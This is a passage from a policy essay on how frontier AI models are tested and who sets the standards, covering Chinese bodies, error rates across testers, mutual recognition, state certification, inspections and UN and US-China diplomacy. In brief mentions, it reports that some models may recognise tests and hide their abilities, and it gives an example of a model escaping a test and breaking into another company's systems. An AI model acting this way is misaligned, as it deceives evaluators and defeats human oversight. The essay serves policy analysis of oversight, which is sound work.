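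The signatories did not announce that the organization would have any power to test models or approve standards. TC260 wants to use it as a platform for cooperation and, in the same passage, calls for countries to align their governance rules and technical standards. This suggests that China may want the organization to promote that alignment. If Laos and Pakistan agreed to accept a safety report from a Chinese laboratory, they would give up very little, because neither trains frontier models, and Chinese developers would have one test for several markets. American developers would then have to take the Chinese test, persuade each government to accept another one, or leave those markets.

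Members do not have to side with China on everything. Indonesia is a founding member, but since November it has needed American licences for advanced chips, so its government would have good reason to accept test reports from both China and the United States.

### A study of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organization that grew out of an annual meeting the CAC helped to run. In November 2026 it published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study of how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. The study gives each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, which are grouped into six dimensions: institutions and organization; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring and response; accountability; and international coordination. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

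| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing, evaluation and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Recognizing certificates across borders and enforcing rules there | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
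| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

On this evidence, countries find it easier to write standards than to check whether anyone meets them. The gap may be wider than the scores suggest. A country gets credit on standards for having national AI standards, belonging to SC 42 or publishing a plan for more standards, none of which requires testing a frontier model. Its verification score depends partly on whether it accredits firms that certify management systems. Such a firm can approve a company's procedures without measuring what its models can do, as happened with Anthropic's ISO certificate.

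The study relies on public documents such as laws, official notices and membership lists. It recorded "no" when it found no evidence, so a country with good but secret tests could score badly. The American framework under Executive Order 14409 would be hard to judge in any study of this kind. For some indicators, the study required records of real enforcement or exercises, which helps to separate working systems from laws that aren't applied. It covers only 24 countries, so "about a quarter" means six, and only three are in the lower-income groups. The study leaves out military AI and doesn't rank countries overall.

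The study proposes that governments coordinate verification at three levels. Assessors would first compare a company's safety promises with its records, then test how its models behave, and eventually use technical methods such as hardware-based proofs and audits that protect private data. A common record would list the assessor, the scope of the test, the remaining risks and the date of the next review. Governments would begin by comparing methods and running joint tests, and only later explore accepting one another's results. This order is sensible because a regulator needs to understand a foreign method before accepting its results. But the study does not propose a pass mark or consequences for models that fail.

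The study's foreign contributors make it harder to dismiss as purely Chinese. Its three leaders were Qiao Qian, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. Chinese participants came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and many other organizations. Foreign participants included Chris Brown of the British Standards Institution, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, John Yeoh of the Cloud Security Alliance and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. However, the writing group was almost entirely Chinese, and no leading American developer is listed as a contributor. The study states that it represents nobody's official position.

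### Whether open-weight models carry Chinese standards abroad

China's open-weight models are probably its best route to foreign users, but their popularity isn't enough to spread Chinese rules abroad. The 2023 measures apply only to services for people in mainland China, so a company in Brazil can run Kimi or Qwen on its own servers without filing anything with the CAC or testing the model on any of TC260's questions.

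Foreign companies can also remove behavior that the Chinese tests require. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and published the new version.

TC260 recognizes this problem and warns that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The new framework also sets out prohibited uses of open models, but a Chinese regulator would have trouble enforcing these abroad. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers answer, in part, that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models and use them for defence. This is a real benefit, but attackers can inspect and modify the same models.

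Some of a developer's choices affect everyone who uses the model's weights. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models. If a developer does this by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data, users everywhere get the less capable version. TC260's published pass marks do not require developers to do this.

A government test before a model is published could affect every later user in the same way. China can require one because the developers work on its territory, and the export controls on AI that it introduced in autumn 2026 may give it a suitable legal tool. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases, but an export licence could in principle depend on a test for cyber or biological abilities. If China did this, it would set a minimum standard for many of the world's open models without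 any foreign government's agreement. It would also slow its own developers while American ones remained free to publish, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

Until then, China's popular models give it a weaker kind of influence. Developers abroad build tools around Qwen or Kimi and may judge new models by how well they work with those tools. The Carnegie Endowment expects China's technical standards to have effects worldwide because China plays such a large part in developing AI. This is plausible for file formats and for how agents connect to other software, but much less likely for a safety test that a user can skip.

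### A separate system or shared methods

There are good reasons to expect a separate Chinese system of standards. China's content rules protect the party's authority, so democracies will not copy them. TC260 lists foreign export controls and "technological monopoly" among the risks to AI's supply chain, which gives China a reason to avoid tests that depend on American hardware. China and the United States also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while AI Safety in China reports that the United States called the UN's new scientific panel "a significant overreach". China could maintain a separate system for a long time because it has its own developers, chips, testing laboratories and international organization.

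Chinese testers look for many of the same dangers as British and American ones. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both test for deception, and the laboratory's yellow and red lines serve much the same purpose as the capability thresholds in American companies' frameworks. The World Internet Conference study cites the EU's Code of Practice as an example of turning general promises into verifiable requirements. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, finds that China, California and New York all expect companies to report serious incidents quickly. At the first meeting of TC260's working group, Zhou Bowen suggested exploring international recognition of test results.

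Much of this similarity is in vocabulary. Two laboratories can both claim to test for "loss of control" but use entirely different tasks, and the Chinese results are hard to compare because they are often anonymous. Running a common test on the same model would provide better evidence of similarity.

Such a test is fairly easy to run on a model with open weights. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a result for Kimi K3, the British institute could download the model, repeat the test and report any difference. The American and British institutes have already tested that model without needing Moonshot's permission. A Chinese laboratory could not do the same with Mythos 5, because Anthropic keeps the weights and chooses who can use the model. If the two sides started with an open model from each country, they could compare methods before either had to reveal anything secret.

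## What it means when few jurisdictions set the standards

Laboratories in London and Shanghai can both download Kimi K3 and test it for dangerous abilities. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Governments in those countries depend on tests that other people wrote, ran and interpreted. How much this matters depends on which of those jobs only a few jurisdictions do.

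### Four kinds of concentration

Writing tests, running them, seeing the results and enforcing the standards are separate jobs, and a few parties may do one job while many do another. These jobs are divided differently in frontier AI than in encryption. In encryption, a single American agency, NIST, publishes standards that much of the world uses, but anyone can read them and try to break them, and each government decides whether its own banks must follow them.

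| Job | Who does it for frontier models | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Mostly developers, plus a few government institutes and specialist firms | High, although much of the software is free |
| Running tests | For closed models, the developer and anyone it admits; for open-weight models, anyone with the skill and the computers | High for closed models, much lower for open ones |
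| Seeing results | Developers first, then the governments they report to | Very high for closed models |
| Enforcing | The US and China before their own developers release a model; other jurisdictions within their own markets | High worldwide, low market by market |

Italy could ban DeepSeek's app without finding out how dangerous the model was. Many governments have this kind of power, but without test results they have no good way to decide when to use it.

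Testing is concentrated in a few countries largely because development is. According to the UN panel's report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries accounted for 88%. The panel also found that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. A government could therefore host every leading developer and still know little about what their models can do.

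### Scarce experts, secret questions and repeated tests

Testing whether a model helps with a biological attack requires understanding both pathogens and language models, and few people understand both. If thirty countries each hired two of these people, they would probably produce thirty weak tests instead of three good ones. This is a strong reason to leave the work to a few institutes.

Some tests may be better written and graded by people who know the local language and services. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might go through mobile-money services in local languages. A team in Nairobi could write a better test for such a scam than a team in Maryland. Foreign testers may also misread the answers. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and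 northern Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An institute that relied on such translations to grade answers could fail a harmless model or pass a dangerous one.

Secrecy is another argument for concentration. A hacking test built on unfixed software flaws is dangerous in itself, and each extra holder could leak it. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the test in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten holders is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

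That calculation matters most if all ten holders have the same questions. If each writes its own, a leak spoils only one test, and developers cannot have trained on the other nine. The argument for very few holders still applies to material that would help an attacker no matter who wrote it, such as details of an unfixed flaw in widely used software. That argument gives much less reason to limit who sees the results.

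Repeated testing also takes developers time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four institutions to govern and develop frontier AI, argues that companies won't want to give every government access in a different way, or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. If ten governments each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, they would delay its launch by twenty weeks. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to two weeks, but the developer would need enough staff to help ten teams. A second test that confirms the first is still worthwhile if the first could easily have been wrong.

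### How much a second tester helps

If a tester misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time, three testers working independently will all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if all three use the same method, they may share its blind spot and all miss the capability 20% of the time.

Adding testers also increases false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 5% of safe models and a single flag blocks release, three independent testers will block about 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³). The table compares this rule with others.

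| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 5% |
| Three testers who make identical errors | 20% | 5% |
| Three independent testers, any alarm blocks release | 0.8% | 14% |
| Three independent testers, two alarms block release | 10% | 0.7% |
| Three independent testers, any alarm starts a review | 6% | 3% |

The last row assumes that the review clears 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous models. This arrangement still produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous models than a single tester. Governments could therefore gain a lot from having several testers without giving each one a veto.

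Whether a veto is worth having depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. In a hypothetical year with 50 new frontier models, five of them dangerous, one tester would miss one of the five and wrongly block about two of the 45 safe models. Three independent testers, each with a veto, would miss almost none but wrongly block about six. The vetoes are worth it if releasing one dangerous model is worse than holding up about four safe ones. That is clearly true for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but probably not for one that sometimes gives bad legal advice.

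This depends on how far the testers' errors overlap. Suppose a flaw common to all three methods hides 10% of dangerous models, and each tester independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each tester still misses about 20% overall, but all three together miss just over 10%. A hundred more testers with the same flaw would not bring that below 10%.

Testers from different countries can still make the same errors. Several national institutes run the same British software, and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science share guidance on automated tests. The model itself can also cause shared errors. The UN panel warns that some models may recognize tests and hide what they can do, which could mislead testers in more than one country. The institutes' joint tests have helped explain why competent testers disagree, but testers may also agree because they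 have made the same error.

Institutes that share methods can compare their results, but they catch more errors when their methods differ. They could reduce this conflict by running a shared core of tests and spending part of their time on their own methods. They would also have to publish their disagreements, since a score averaged across three institutes could hide a problem that only one of them found.

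### Uncorrected errors, favouritism and countries with no say

The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch errors in the NSA's classified benchmark. This concern has a precedent in encryption. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a backdoor for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in such a backdoor.

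The case supports the critics of concentration, because a flaw that outsiders had described stayed in an official standard for seven years. But the outsiders could find the flaw only because NIST had published the method. The best reply is that one prominent public standard may get more expert scrutiny than thirty obscure ones. That reply fails for a secret benchmark, because the agency that writes the test also controls who sees it.

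A standard-setter may also favour its own companies or security services. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, one reason it gave was that the companies were American. Spreading the power among more governments would not end favouritism, because each could write tests that suit its own developers, much as countries have used technical rules to keep out foreign food and cars.

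Favouritism is less of a worry for dangers that also threaten the country setting the standards. A model that helps make a pathogen threatens Americans and Chinese as much as anyone, so both governments have good reason to test for it honestly. Favouritism is a greater worry for a model that is unusually good at breaking into foreign networks, because the home government's own hackers may want to use it. Other countries have the most reason to test that ability themselves, but they are the least likely to get early access to the model.

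Many of the countries at risk have little influence over these standards. The UN panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It also considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because local defences are weaker. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, a hospital in Dakar may recover more slowly than one in Boston, but Senegal had no part in deciding whether the model was safe to release.

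Defenders of leaving standards to a few jurisdictions can fairly answer that Senegal benefits from American and British tests without paying for them, and that a standard needing the consent of 193 governments would never exist. But other countries can have a say without a veto. They could propose tests, see results that concern them and get early warning of a dangerous release. None of these would require a government to share its secret test questions.

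The case for concentrating power in a few jurisdictions is therefore strongest for writing and holding the most dangerous tests. The strongest objections are to letting only those jurisdictions see the results and decide what risk is acceptable. An arrangement for sharing power should be judged by which of these tasks it opens to more jurisdictions.

### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept each other's tests or certificates. A developer whose model had undergone a biology test in Britain would not have to put it through another in Japan.

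Drug regulation offers a precedent for accepting another country's findings while keeping one's own standards. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work until they revised it almost twenty years later. American officials then assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states one at a time, finishing in 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. Similarly, Japan could accept a British finding that a model raises novices' success rate by eight percentage points, then decide by its own standard whether the model passes.

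If countries accepted each other's verdicts as well as each other's measurements, the most lenient country could set the standard for all of them. Suppose Britain allowed an increase of up to five points, Japan allowed up to ten, and each had to accept the other's certificates. A developer whose model showed an eight-point increase would apply in Japan and then sell the model in both countries.

When one jurisdiction recognizes another's tests, it also gives up a second check on the results. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, foreign regulators had relied heavily on the American FAA's approval of the aircraft. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded it before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. AI testers could keep some of that independence by repeating a random sample of each other's tests. If Japan repeated one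 British test in five, it would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of the first ten. A fault that affected every test would then probably be found early, at a fifth of the cost of repeating them all.

Governments are not ready even for mutual recognition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies two obstacles: jurisdictions demand different kinds of evidence, and inconsistent test methods make results hard to reproduce. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) sets out a phased plan for making AI rules and systems work together, with mutual recognition in the third phase, two to four years in.

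Progress would not need a treaty, however. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that if several institutes agreed on the best way to test for a danger, and their governments wrote that method into national rules, it would already be a standard.

### Certifying governments

Mutual recognition leaves out countries that don't test at all. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to bring them in. A new International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or models, in four steps:

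1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses developers.
3. The organization checks that the state has passed the law and can enforce it.
4. Certified states refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them AI chips.

The licences would cover large data centres, companies that use a lot of computing power for training, and models above a compute threshold. The proposed example is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

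The fourth step could be a condition of certification. States often fail to enforce agreements because each hopes others will bear the burden of punishing a violator. Under this condition, a state that kept trading with violators would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would happen unless states acted to stop it.

The threat of trade restrictions works only on a state that would lose more from them than from complying. Suppose a country exports $20 billion of AI-related goods a year and would have to spend $2 billion a year on compliance. If it counted the full value of lost exports, it would comply once certified states bought more than 10% of those goods. A small country that sells mostly to Europe would soon give in. The United States could hold out because it has a huge home market and most of the leading developers, and few countries would want to give up American AI to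 punish it. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could weaken the agreement or leave it, one after another.

One study found that treaties linked to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, because states may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and aircraft. Its member states can ground planes, though ICAO itself cannot. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts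 from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Aviation is easier to govern this way than AI. A plane has to land somewhere, and an official can turn it away. Model weights can cross a border unnoticed, and a car maker could use an uncertified model to design its brakes without leaving any sign in the car. ICAO also has detailed technical standards to audit against, whereas the proposed organization would first need governments to agree on a minimum standard for AI. Crashes show regulators where their rules have failed, but a dangerous ability that testers missed may stay hidden until someone uses it.

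The political conditions are also worse for AI than for aviation. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers broadly want the same things from aviation but have more divergent interests in AI. Still, the United States and China would find certification easier to accept than inspections, because each country's own regulator would deal with its developers and foreign officials could stay out of its laboratories.

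### Sending in inspectors

An international inspectorate would check developers or data centres directly. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with a government's declarations. The agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council.

Outside inspectors are more credible than people who check their own work. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to elevator inspection, where a sign saying that the building's owner had checked the elevator would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector. A developer that tests its own model has the same credibility problem, as does, to some extent, a government that tests models from its country's most valuable companies.

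The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and lets them choose which civilian sites to open to IAEA inspectors. If an AI treaty made the same exception for the leading states, it would leave out nearly every frontier developer. Without that exception, its inspectors would need more access to the great powers than the IAEA has ever had. The Security Council would be little help in a dispute, since the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

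Nuclear material is easier to measure than the danger an AI model poses. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and an inspector can weigh it. No comparable quantity separates a model that gives a novice dangerous help from one that doesn't. Inspectors could count chips and check that a developer was running the model it had tested, but they would still need a standard for the test.

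Inspectors might also learn secrets. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology. An inspector who saw how a leading laboratory trained its models could leave with knowledge worth billions of dollars, even without taking any documents.

The IAEA's board may be a better model for an AI body than its inspections. The board reserves ten seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI body could keep the leading states involved in a similar way, but it would need fewer reserved seats because so few countries train frontier models.

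| | Mutual recognition | Certified states | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | One national institute on behalf of several | Each state's regulator, which the organization audits | International staff |
| What countries share | Test results | Minimum rules for oversight | The checking itself |
| Cost of staying out | Developers have to take more tests | The state loses trade | Depends on political pressure |
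| Likeliest cause of failure | Members have different pass marks | A large state refuses to join | The leading AI states refuse access |

Recognizing each other's measurements is the only one of the three that institutes could start soon, because they could do it for one danger at a time. This would mainly help countries that already have institutes. Certification would do more for other countries, but it needs an agreement that does not yet exist.

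### What diplomacy has produced

The UN has so far identified gaps in how AI is evaluated but has not produced a test of its own. Its scientific panel, which has two members from the United States and two from China, reports evidence without recommending policy and does not cover military AI. In July 2026 the panel found that jurisdictions had no comparable evaluation standards, and that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, without independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft. It suggested a continuous UN-based forum where developers, governments and scientists could discuss such problems.

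The panel presented its report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. The meeting was open to all 193 UN members, with about 1,500 delegates expected, according to National Business Daily's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). Its four priorities were AI's opportunities and effects, unequal capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a call for inclusive and collaborative governance but mentions no common test or threshold. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

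A body like this has to be careful not to overreach. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific credibility fall out of balance. If the panel proposed a pass mark for biology tests, governments would accuse it of making policy. It could more safely study how often different institutes miss the same dangers, which would provide measured values for the error calculation above.

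In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to test their systems before and after release. Since 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. This makes their practices easier to compare, but each company still chooses its own tests.

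Talks between the United States and China have moved faster, though mostly on other subjects. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' view that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

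Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). But the governments did announce a regular dialogue, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and will speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions shared tests.

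The incident channel could still lead to a small common standard. Officials will have to decide which incidents are worth reporting, such as a model escaping from a test and breaking into another company's systems. If both governments used the same definition, they would have agreed on at least one kind of behaviour that testers should look for.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to "minimum guardrails", which could mean anything from a common test to a promise to keep talking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically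 that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise concerns how armies use AI, so testing a model before release could not show whether they were keeping it.

### What other governments ask for

At the Geneva meeting, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was "too consequential to be shaped by a few". Speakers from governments, companies and universities asked for a narrower digital divide, more technical cooperation, and practical measures instead of abstract ethics. These are mostly requests for the means to take part, which come before any argument about whose standards to use.

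Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the meeting that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting, according to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). He said China was helping to build that capacity through the UN. The gap is real, but a country that trains another's testers also gains influence over the tests they use. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization could gain influence in the same way, and Britain does so through its free software.

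The UN panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and placements where regulators can gain technical experience. A regional institute would be affordable. If twenty countries each paid $2 million a year, it would have $40 million, four times the American centre's budget and about half the British one's. Its staff could test open-weight models straight away, in languages that the American and British institutes neglect, and could repeat other institutes' tests to look for errors. They would still need permission from the developer, and perhaps from the developer's government, to test a closed model before its release.
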